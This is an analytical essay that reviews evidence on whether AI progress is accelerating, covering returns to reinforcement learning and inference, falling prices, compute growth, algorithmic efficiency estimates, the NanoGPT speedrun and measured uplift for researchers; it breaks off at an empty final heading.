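Forecasters at the AI Futures Project object to using a fixed exchange rate between kinds of compute. They compare how well OpenAI's older and newer models do on METR's tasks as the number of tokens increases. GPT-4o levels off at a time horizon of about ten minutes, however many tokens it uses, while GPT-5 gets past two hours. For a ten-minute task, GPT-5 may be slightly more expensive. For a two-hour task, no practical amount of extra inference would let GPT-4o match it, so better training is worth an almost unlimited increase in inference.

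They also point to Claude Opus 4.5, which reached high scores on SWE-bench Verified with about a fifth of the tokens that Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 had needed two months earlier, at 1 to 1.7 times the price per token. They think most of the important recent gains did not come from longer answers.

Their comparison is a strong objection to using Ord's exchange rates on hard tasks, but much weaker evidence about the returns to reinforcement learning itself, because GPT-5 also differs from GPT-4o in its pretraining and data. If reinforcement learning contributed only part of the gain, its returns could be as poor as Ord says.

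*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, which used more than 400,000 hours of chip time. The researchers argue that reinforcement learning had no equivalent of the scaling laws used to predict pretraining results, and they fit S-shaped curves to their own runs. Because an S-shaped curve flattens as it nears a ceiling, a slope from its steep middle, where most of Ord's data points lie, is too optimistic for a training run near the top, unless developers find harder problems or better methods that raise the ceiling.

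The public index kept rising by about 15 points a year through June 2026, eight months after Ord's essay, so it does not yet show the end of easy gains that he expects. This is only mild evidence against his view, because he allowed for one more jump and companies could have offset weaker returns with gains elsewhere.

### Compute spent while answering

A developer pays for training once but for inference every time someone uses the model. Ord estimates that the first reasoning models cost about 1% more to train than the models they were built from. Their best results required answers about 30 times as long. A gain from longer answers raises a capability index as much as the same gain from better training, but it makes every use of the model more expensive.

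In July 2026, METR proposed measuring what this spending buys by an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and human experts would make equal progress on the same problem. The agent makes more progress than the experts on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The measure suits problems with a numerical score, such as making a program run faster.

METR estimated how much work goes into improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed error in the shortest time on eight Nvidia chips. Contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and asked a language model to estimate the work behind each record. From these sources, it estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

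Six AI models then had up to $10,000 each to spend on improving a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up on retesting. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster. Opus 4.8 and the other recent models kept finding improvements as their spending rose into the thousands of dollars, and each doubling of the budget added a similar amount. The older models soon levelled off.

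This suggests that returns to inference improve with each generation, because newer models can put a larger budget to use. The dollar figures are much less certain. Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon would be $120 if people needed $1,000 for each 1%, and $14,400 if they needed $10,000. Test runs on the chips also made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most attempts, so the results depend on how well an agent chooses its experiments as well as on how long it thinks.

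Inference bills can rise without returns falling. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, argues that cost per task has risen because models now complete longer tasks. At the task length where they succeed half the time, frontier models cost about 3% as much as a person, and this share has not increased. If a person costs $150 an hour, a model at 3% costs $4.50 for a one-hour task and $72 for a 16-hour task, with the same percentage saving on both.

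### What falling prices measure

Prices are the best outside evidence on inference, since companies publish them but keep most of their compute figures secret. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running a benchmark by multiplying the tokens a model used by the price per token. They then estimated how this cost changed between April 2024 and November 2025 for models with the same score, including only models that no earlier one had beaten on both score and cost.

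The cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on the science test GPQA Diamond and 11.7 on the math test AIME. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was 4.7, but with only 13 data points the 90% interval ran from 0.7 to 32, so the cost may even have risen. Better methods, cheaper hardware and stronger competition all contributed to the declines.

Meanwhile, the cost of running the record-setting model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. This can happen even while the price of inference falls. If the price falls tenfold but the next record takes a hundred times as much inference, the record costs ten times as much. Redwood Research's explanation doesn't fully account for this rise, because each benchmark contains the same tasks every year. Developers used larger models or longer answers to solve more of the tasks.

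Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how fast scores would have risen at a constant cost. This adjustment reduced the yearly gain on GPQA Diamond by about half, from 1.30 to 0.68 units on the S-curve's scale, but by only about a fifth on SWE-bench Verified and a sixth on AIME. It made no difference among the seven models that set GPQA Diamond records. Seven models are too few to settle the question, but the halving may reflect the mix of cheap and expensive models on sale more than progress at the frontier.

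Other estimates of the fall in price range from almost nothing to several hundredfold. Epoch AI found that the price per token of matching an earlier milestone fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the milestone. Price per token doesn't account for the longer answers of reasoning models, which is one reason Gundlach and colleagues got smaller figures. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the lowest price of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of 13 per year.

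*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates how the average list price per token changes for models of equal capability, using an index like the ones statisticians use for computers. This price fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, almost entirely because new models cost about as much as older, weaker ones. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, and there was no clear fall in the first seven months of 2026.

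| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, milestones | Price per token to match an earlier score | 9 to 900 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a fixed score | 5 to 10 times |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Cheapest way to reach a given performance | 13 times |
| Zhu, per token | Average list price at equal capability | 1.7 times |
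| Zhu, per task | Average price of a completed task at equal capability | Unclear |

The price per completed task matters most to a user, and it is the hardest to measure. Zhu's three versions of it move in different directions. One rises at a yearly rate of 0.31 on a logarithmic scale from April 2025, another rises at 0.79 from September 2025, and a third falls at 0.48 from March 2026. All three intervals include zero. Zhu reported a per-task result in an August version of the paper and withdrew it in November. His token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, so he had to assume that each model had always used the same number of tokens. The data also cover too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch AI's figure of 13.

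Zhu also rebuilt his capability scale without six benchmarks that models may have seen in training. The new scale ranked the models almost exactly as before, with a correlation of 0.998, but it changed the distances between them. Under two of his three ways of handling measurement error, most of the price fall disappeared. Any estimate of capability per unit of compute also depends on those distances, so the earlier doubt about whether equal steps on an index mean equal progress applies here.

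Prices are only a loose guide to how much compute a task needs, because profit margins and chip rental prices also change. In spring 2026, Benjamin Todd reported in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the rental price of computing power had risen by 30% in four months, after falling by about 30% a year. In such a period, a model can need less compute for a task without becoming cheaper to use.

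### Lower returns or slower growth

In the first section's equation, progress can slow because b, the number of index points added by each tenfold increase in effective compute, falls, or because effective compute grows more slowly. On the earlier illustrative trend, a drop in b from 10 to 7 would cut the yearly gain from 14.8 points to 10.3. A drop in compute growth from 5x to 1.8x a year would have the same effect. The two slowdowns would look identical on a chart of the index.

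More chips can reverse a slowdown in compute growth within a year or two. But if returns have fallen, the same chips add less capability, and investors have less reason to pay for them. A fall in b would also reduce the benefit of better methods, because in this model efficiency gains work by raising effective compute.

### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown on average about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6). More recent evidence comes mainly from budgets. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly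 three times its 2025 budget.

Spending and compute can grow at different rates. Four times the money buys 5.7 times the compute if the price of a unit of compute falls by 30% over the year, but only 3.1 times if the price rises by 30%. Compute budgets also cover experiments and serving customers, so a company could spend four times as much without making its largest training run four times as big.

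The total supply of compute is growing more slowly than the leading companies' budgets. Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6x in a year. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x, because agents also depend on memory and connections between chips. The supply of inference may therefore grow faster than the supply of training compute.

The leading laboratories' compute can grow faster than the world's total AI compute for a while if they take a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. If those five had 45%, and their compute grew 4x a year while the world's grew 2.6x, they would be using all of it in less than two years. After that, their compute could grow no faster than the world's.

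#### Chips, money, time and power

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. Output can still rise fast. Epoch AI reports that the total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

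Money doesn't seem to be the tightest limit yet. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) put the large cloud companies' capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion and said this was still too little to meet demand. In August, Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's plans that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to compute growth. Ord's argument about budgets is compatible with these findings because it concerns what happens after several more years of growth at this rate.

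Growth in the length of training runs may end sooner. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, but a run that lasts too long misses out on better chips and methods that appear while it is under way. If run lengths stopped growing and nothing made up for it, the fivefold yearly increase in training compute would fall to about threefold. On the illustrative trend, the index would then gain 12.4 points a year instead of 14.8. Epoch AI says this could happen after 2027, though developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

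Electricity also limits growth. Ord estimates that for reinforcement learning to deliver another jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, a company would need a million times Grok 4's training compute, which would take five years of the whole world's electricity production. That limit is little help in predicting the next tenfold increase in compute, which depends more on how quickly companies can build and connect new sites.

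A sudden rise in compute can also look like an acceleration. In spring 2026, Todd suggested that Claude Mythos might have scored highly because of an unusually large training run that Anthropic could not keep repeating. His main evidence was that the model's price was about five times that of earlier models, which suggested it was about five times as large. METR later concluded that faster compute growth had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic, but Todd's explanation was reasonable given only the scores and the price.

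### Which readings would favour each view

One could divide the yearly gain on an index by the growth in physical compute. The illustrative trend shows how this ratio would look in four cases.

| Case | Compute, per year | Index points, per year | Points per tenfold increase in physical compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting trend | 5x | 14.8 | 21 |
| Efficiency progress doubles in speed | 5x | 22.6 | 32 |
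| Yearly compute factor halves | 2.5x | 11.8 | 30 |
| Returns fall (b drops from 10 to 7) | 5x | 10.3 | 15 |

The ratio rises to about 30 when better methods arrive twice as fast, but also when compute growth slows, because methods keep improving anyway. A high ratio therefore doesn't prove acceleration. The accelerating view is supported only if the index gains more points a year than before while compute grows at its usual rate. On the steady view, the index should gain about 15 points a year from roughly fivefold growth in compute. If the gain shrinks while compute growth doesn't slow, returns have fallen, which is the more serious version of the slowing view. If both the gain and compute growth shrink, the more likely cause is a shortage of chips, time or money.

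Falling prices do much less to distinguish the three views. All three predict that the price of any level of performance already reached will keep falling, so only a clear change in the rate of decline would count as evidence. But published estimates of that rate differ more between methods than the rate could plausibly change from one year to the next.

Outsiders can rarely measure capability per unit of compute at the frontier, because there appear to be no public estimates of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, then a year old, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Misestimating a model's compute by a factor of two shifts its expected score by 3 points, a fifth of a year's progress. Even a correct total would not show how much of the compute went to reinforcement learning.

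A laboratory can get a much better estimate of b by running one fixed training recipe at several sizes and measuring b directly, then repeating the test with next year's recipe. Outsiders can try something similar with open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. Gundlach and colleagues point out that anyone can run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the hardware. But most of the best scores in their data came from closed models, and a change in returns at the frontier might take months to reach the open ones.

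## The trend in algorithmic efficiency

In 2024, researchers estimated that the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about threefold a year. Two estimates from late 2025 were sixfold and up to sixtyfold a year. Much of the increase comes from differences in what the researchers measured. If the estimates were comparable, the highest would suggest that efficiency progress had become almost four times as fast, since the logarithm of 60 is 3.7 times the logarithm of 3.

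### How researchers estimate efficiency

The most direct method starts with a fixed score on a benchmark or index. An analyst lists the models that have reached it, keeps those that used less training compute than any before them, and fits a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. If the lowest training compute used to reach that score fell from 10^24 FLOP one year to 10^23 the next, efficiency improved tenfold.

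For example, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies that training efficiency improved at a rate of roughly 40x a year. But it writes much longer answers, so higher inference costs offset part of the saving in training.

The estimated contribution of better methods also depends on which target score the analyst picks. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an older design can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes better methods look unimportant. The older design might never reach a hard target with any realistic amount of compute, in which case better methods get almost all the credit.

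Ho and colleagues instead use a version of the first section's equation that separates compute from methods:

C = s ln(F) + q

C is again a model's capability score, F is its training compute, and q is the quality of its methods. The slope s, like b earlier, is the gain in capability from extra compute. The researchers estimated s by comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Llama, Meta's open-weight models, because each generation used a single training recipe. They then subtracted the contribution of compute from the scores of record-setting models and measured how fast q rose. If q rises by Δq in a year, the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of exp(Δq / s). Their values of 0.297 for Δq and 0.168 for s give the central estimate of 6x.

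Small changes in the slope s have large effects on the estimated growth in algorithmic efficiency. The slope from Llama 2 gives an estimate of 4x a year, and the slope from Llama 3.1 gives 20x. s is estimated from only 12 models, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 differs from the others.

The threefold estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on tests of how well models predict text. The compute required to reach a given score halved about every 8 months, with a 90% interval from 2 to 22 months, or efficiency gains of 64x to 1.5x a year. The calculation incorrectly assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date, and correcting for this might make the estimated growth up to nine times slower.

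*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the highest figure. Scher applied the direct method to models from 2023 to 2025, estimating the rate at several score levels on an average of ten benchmarks. The median rate was 16x a year, and an average using weights he chose by judgement was about 60x a year.

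| Estimate | Data | Yearly improvement | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability index, with s from 12 Llama models | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Scher, overall judgement | Average of ten benchmarks, 2023–2025, and earlier studies | 20x | 2x to 200x |

Anson Ho, the lead author of the first two studies, gives his own best guess as 10x a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x.

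Some estimates agree more closely, but this is weak evidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) lists three between about 3x and 4x a year. One is from the 2024 study, another is an informal guess Amodei made in 2025, and the third concerns the cost of running models, not training them.

### Matching an old result and pushing the frontier

Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly developers learn to match an existing result with less compute. Frontier progress is the gain in the best models' capability that comes from better methods, for a given growth in compute. The disagreement over whether AI progress is accelerating or slowing is about frontier progress, but catch-up progress is easier to measure because the result to match already exists.

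Catch-up is probably faster. The first company to reach a score may use far more compute than it needs to, and its success shows others that the score is possible. Later developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute spent on the original model. Distillation alone also does not produce a model more capable than the one it copies.

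One of Scher's score levels shows how much an inefficient first model can distort the trend. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in his data to reach a score of 45, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with roughly a tenth of the compute. The fitted trend at that level is 30,000x a year, even though algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. When a critic pointed this out, Scher removed Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model, Llama 3.1 405B. The weighted average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x, so these two models do not explain the whole gap.

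When Ho and colleagues applied the direct method to their own index, the median was about 10x a year, compared with 6x from their main method. Measuring catch-up progress instead of frontier progress therefore explains part of the difference between 6x and Scher's figures, and the rest must come from his choice of index, models and weights.

The measured rate also depends on the period studied. The 2024 study ended before reasoning models appeared, and it covered only pretraining. Epoch AI has estimated that early reasoning models improved results on some science and mathematics tests by as much as would about ten times the training compute. Spread over two years, a single tenfold gain multiplies the annual rate by 3.2, enough to raise a 3x trend to almost 10x. Once the period studied no longer included that gain, the measured rate would fall back even if researchers kept making other improvements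 as fast as before.

Scher also made a testable forecast. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, scored about 66 on his chosen index in September 2025. He predicted that a year later, the least compute needed to train a model that scores 65 would be about a twentieth of that. His critic, who considered the method unreliable, predicted about a thirteenth. No one appears to have published a result for either forecast yet, but even a correct forecast would be weak evidence about frontier progress, because developers could keep reducing the compute needed to match the best models for years after the frontier stopped advancing.

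### Gains that appear only at large scale

At 10x a year, efficiency would have improved about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Anson Ho finds this hard to believe because the two designs do not look different enough to explain such a gain.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to find the source of earlier gains. They removed one improvement at a time from a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same prediction error. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. With all of them, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design it replaced, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate savings.

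The researchers then trained both designs at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one target error, but 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extrapolated these trends to a typical training run of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP:

| Change since 2012 | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Transformers replace LSTMs | 352x |
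| Developers balance model size and data better | 3.7x |
| All other changes in the study | 2.6x |
| Total | about 3,360x |

The total corresponds to 2.1x a year. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88% of it, and both save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. The second change came in 2022, when a study showed that developers with more compute should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. Earlier advice was to use more of the extra compute for larger models.

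The largest LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the figures for 2023 extrapolate the trend by about five orders of magnitude. LSTMs might also scale better with more careful tuning. The two large changes still explained most of the gain when the researchers varied the measured difference in scaling by 25% either way. But the study stops in 2023 and does not cover reinforcement learning.

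If this account is right, efficiency can appear to improve even when nobody has invented anything. Suppose a company trains the same modern design every year, with compute growing at its historical rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the design's efficiency would seem to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because its advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. It would not improve at all compared with an ordinary transformer. An estimate of efficiency progress therefore means little unless the analyst names the older method used for comparison.

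### What this means for the compute indicator

The illustrative table in the first section treated growth in compute and efficiency as independent. But if some methods improve efficiency only at large scale, a slowdown in compute would also reduce the measured gain in efficiency. Suppose half of the sixfold yearly gain, on a logarithmic scale, depends on compute continuing to grow fivefold a year. If compute stopped growing, efficiency would improve 2.4x a year, and the index would gain 3.9 points a year instead of the 7.8 in the table. The shortage of chips for experiments, described earlier, would slow progress further.

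Agreement between the two indicators is then weaker evidence than it looks. If both slowed down, an analyst might count two separate signs of diminishing returns when a chip shortage had caused both.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that researchers developed methods suited to large training runs because they expected compute to grow. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that work well at the existing scale, and efficiency gains would slow less than the historical pattern implies. Past data cannot settle this, because compute grew throughout the period.

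Compute growth is also not the only source of efficiency gains, since GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute.

#### The role of better data

Better training data could explain part of the gain. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that it explains most of it. Developers once trained models on largely unfiltered web pages, but they now filter the text heavily and add synthetic examples for the tasks they want models to perform.

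*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested the idea with one public model recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. Patel and Han trained small models on different combinations of recipe and dataset and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest dataset reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe by a factor of 3.7. Together they improved efficiency by about 15x over six years (1.57x a year), much less than 44x, the product of the two factors.

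The experiment supports Millidge's view for small models, but Patel and Han expect filtering to matter less in large ones, which have room for lower-quality text. Most of their datasets are selected from the same collection of web pages. Without new text, the gains from better selection are limited, so this source of efficiency could run out even if researchers kept improving model designs.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

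The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that holds the data and hardware fixed. Contestants train a model with about 124 million parameters on a standard set of web text until its prediction error falls to 3.28. METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement, or roughly 6.5x a year.

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach's analysis of the contest, estimates that nearly all of the speedup came from doing fewer calculations rather than running the chips more efficiently. The contest therefore measures something close to algorithmic efficiency. But the average of 6.5x a year combines very different periods, as adding dates from *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* shows.

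| Period | Training time | Yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 to about 3 minutes | 58x |
| January to July 2025 | about 3 minutes throughout | about 1x |
| July 2025 to March 2026 | about 3 to 1.43 minutes | 3x |

Someone following the contest could reasonably have concluded in July 2025 that contestants had run out of ideas, and by March 2026 could have reported that progress was accelerating.

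#### What the records consist of

A METR researcher, with help from Claude Code, classified every record by the origin of its main idea. Ideas that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, ideas they adapted from existing work by a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest by a factor of 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records relied mainly on an invented idea, compared with a third of the later ones.

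The early 58x rate was therefore mostly catch-up progress. The contest began with a simple program that lacked many known improvements, which contestants then added. Holding data and model size fixed, Gundlach compared the recent records with the original 2019 GPT-2 and found an improvement of only about 1.6x a year. This is close to Patel and Han's result, though they also changed the data.

METR also classified the ideas by depth. Shallow and moderate ones, such as switching to a faster library or adapting a known technique, produced about 21x of the 31x speedup. The most important invention was Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Developers later used it to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

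Four of the 77 records are credited jointly to an AI agent and a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, although one agent found that the program had been ignoring a setting for months without anyone noticing. Recent human records are often no deeper. Nobody has published how many times the agents failed before succeeding or how much human guidance they received. Four records are too few to show whether agents have shallower ideas than people.

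Later agents have done more, but their gains have been small. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two coding agents that entered a separate track for reaching the target in the fewest training steps. After about 10,000 runs, the better agent needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. In the July experiment from the previous section, the contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the best agents' ideas good enough to accept, but called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs".

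#### Are the ideas running out?

The work needed for each further improvement is a better test of whether ideas are running out than the dates of the records, because the dates also depend on how many people take part. If twice as many volunteers joined, they could set records twice as fast even if ideas were just as hard to find.

METR (2026) found no clear rise in the work per improvement, estimating about 16 hours for each 1% gain throughout the range from 3 minutes to 1.5 minutes. In the earlier growth equation, this corresponds to a β close to zero, which means that ideas did not take more work to find. The two contributors METR interviewed said that the remaining ideas were harder to find, but that their increased skill and better tools roughly offset this. The evidence is thin because it rests on these interviews and a language model's guesses, and METR itself doubts that the work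 per improvement would stay constant over a wider range.

A 124-million-parameter model is also a poor guide to the frontier. The contest's founder has said that some of the tricks will probably not work in larger models. The contest can also miss improvements that matter only at large scale, which produced most of the historical gain according to Gundlach and colleagues. Agents may have been trained on earlier solutions, and the public record leaves out failed ideas. A speedup in the contest would show that someone had become better at improving small models, but it would be only weak evidence of faster progress at the frontier.

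### Acceleration, a steady trend and exhaustion

The table shows what different rates of efficiency progress would look like. The middle column starts from Ho and colleagues' 6x a year. The last column starts from the 1.43-minute record of March 2026 and uses the average pace since January 2025, about 1.9x a year.

| Efficiency progress | Yearly fall in compute for a fixed score | Speedrun record in March 2027 |
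|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 36x | 24 seconds |
| Steady | 6x | 45 seconds |
| Half as fast | 2.4x | 62 seconds |
| Stopped | 1x | 86 seconds |

An early result falls between two of these rows. According to a social media post by Wang (2026), an AI system cut the record to 77.34 seconds in June 2026. At a steady pace, the record would have reached about 75 seconds by then, and at half that pace, about 80. Three months is too short a period to tell the two paces apart, because the record did not change for half of 2025 and then fell quickly.

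A change in the trend would take much longer to detect in the estimates for frontier models. Using the slope from the first Llama generation, Ho and colleagues estimated that q rises by 0.30 a year, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.48. If efficiency progress doubled in speed, q would rise by 0.60 a year. If the original estimate rests on about three years of data, and new models arrive at the same rate with equally noisy scores, a test comparing the old and new rates at the usual 95% standard would have a 50% chance of detecting the doubling after about two and a half years and an 80% chance after about four. With the figures for the other two Llama generations, reaching a 50% chance would take about one and a half years or almost four.

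This method might never detect a smaller change. If efficiency progress became 1.5 times as fast, or half as fast, the yearly rise in q would change by only 0.15. The uncertainty in the original rate alone is too large for the test to detect a change of that size, so no amount of new data would be enough without a better estimate of the past rate.

Researchers could get a better estimate by retraining old recipes, as Patel and Han did. Their estimate of 1.57x a year is accurate to within about 0.08, although this margin leaves out some uncertainty from tuning. But the largest known training run used about 50 million times as much compute as their largest models. Repeating the comparison every year at several larger scales would show whether methods were improving faster and whether the newest methods still depended on growth in compute.

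## How much AI tools speed up individual researchers

If AI is speeding up algorithmic progress, researchers should be getting more done long before estimates of algorithmic efficiency are precise enough to show it. This makes uplift, the ratio of what a person gets done with AI tools to what they get done without them, an obvious leading indicator. Published measurements range from a 19% slowdown in early 2025 to a thirteenfold time saving in January 2026. The tools improved between those dates, but much of the gap is due to the methods measuring different things.

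### Three definitions of uplift

Suppose a software engineer spends four hours a day writing documents and four hours writing code changes, and each document or change takes an hour. AI then doubles the speed of writing code changes but doesn't help with documents. METR (2026) uses this example to distinguish three measures:

- Uplift on old tasks is the time saving on the engineer's former workload. Four documents and four code changes used to take eight hours and now take six, so the uplift is 1.33.
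- Uplift on new tasks is the time saving on the workload the engineer chooses once AI is available. An engineer who still divides the day equally now finishes four documents and eight code changes. Without AI they would have taken 12 hours instead of eight, so the uplift is 1.5.
- Uplift in value is the increase in useful output. If value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of code changes, it rises by a factor of 1.41.

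Uplift on old tasks understates the uplift in value because it ignores the benefit of shifting time towards work that AI has made quicker. Uplift on new tasks overstates it because it includes work that wasn't worth doing before, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". The gap between the two measures widens as AI improves. If AI let people make code changes five times as fast, the uplift would be 1.67 on old tasks, 2.24 in value and 3 on new tasks. This ordering assumes that people know how much AI helps them and divide their time accordingly.

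### Randomised trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial, which used AI tools available from February to June 2025. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers described every task before the coin flip, so they could not appear more productive just by writing longer code or splitting a task into pieces.

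Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. They thought they had worked 1.25 times as fast with AI but had actually worked 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated its effect on their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Economics experts had predicted a time saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

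Screen recordings and interviews suggested several causes for the slowdown. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work. They also knew their large, complicated projects very well, which left less room for AI to help. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or later models. One participant also wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that newer models could do far more with less guidance. The slowdown is now a historical result, but the gap between what the programmers believed and what was measured still matters for every survey that asks people how much AI speeds them up.

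METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits in 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the data unreliable because the developers and tasks that benefited most from AI were often missing. Some developers refused to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those METR surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks on which METR had ruled out AI.

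A trial underestimates the uplift from AI if developers withhold the tasks on which AI helps most. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on 70% of a developer's work and 80% on the other 30%. A trial of all the work would measure a saving of 31%, or an uplift of 1.45. If the developer withheld that 30%, the trial would measure a saving of only 10%, or an uplift of 1.11.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people, and developers who ran several agents at once struggled to report their hours. METR thinks AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much. As tools improve, fewer people are willing to work without them, so trials of this kind would become least reliable when acceleration was strongest. METR could instead give everyone the same tasks, which would stop developers from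 holding tasks back but would not show how AI changes the work they choose.

### Surveys

People who refuse to work without AI can still estimate how much they would get done without it. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked three questions about how much AI increased the value of their work, including how long they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would need to replace them. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. When METR asked how much faster AI made their tasks, the median was 3 times, as one would expect if respondents were thinking of tasks they now choose because AI makes them quick.

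The main source of bias is that respondents have to imagine a month that never happened. If they overestimated their uplift by a factor of 1.5, as participants in the first trial did, a median of 2 would fall to about 1.3, though different people with newer tools may misjudge their uplift by a different amount. METR's own employees, who knew about that trial, reported less uplift than any other group. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two value questions. It found public work from only two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Selection is another problem, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

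Constant exaggeration matters less for detecting acceleration than for estimating the level of uplift. On one value question, the median was 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 for March 2027. If everyone exaggerated by the same factor in both years, the true uplift still grew by a factor of about 1.5. But respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory, and people who believe AI is improving quickly may remember the past as slower than it was. METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would remove that problem.

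Reported gains were larger at Anthropic, a leading AI laboratory. *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 employees from Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic asked about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some of the work they took on only because they had AI, but it still expects the true uplift to be somewhat lower.

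### Records of work with AI agents

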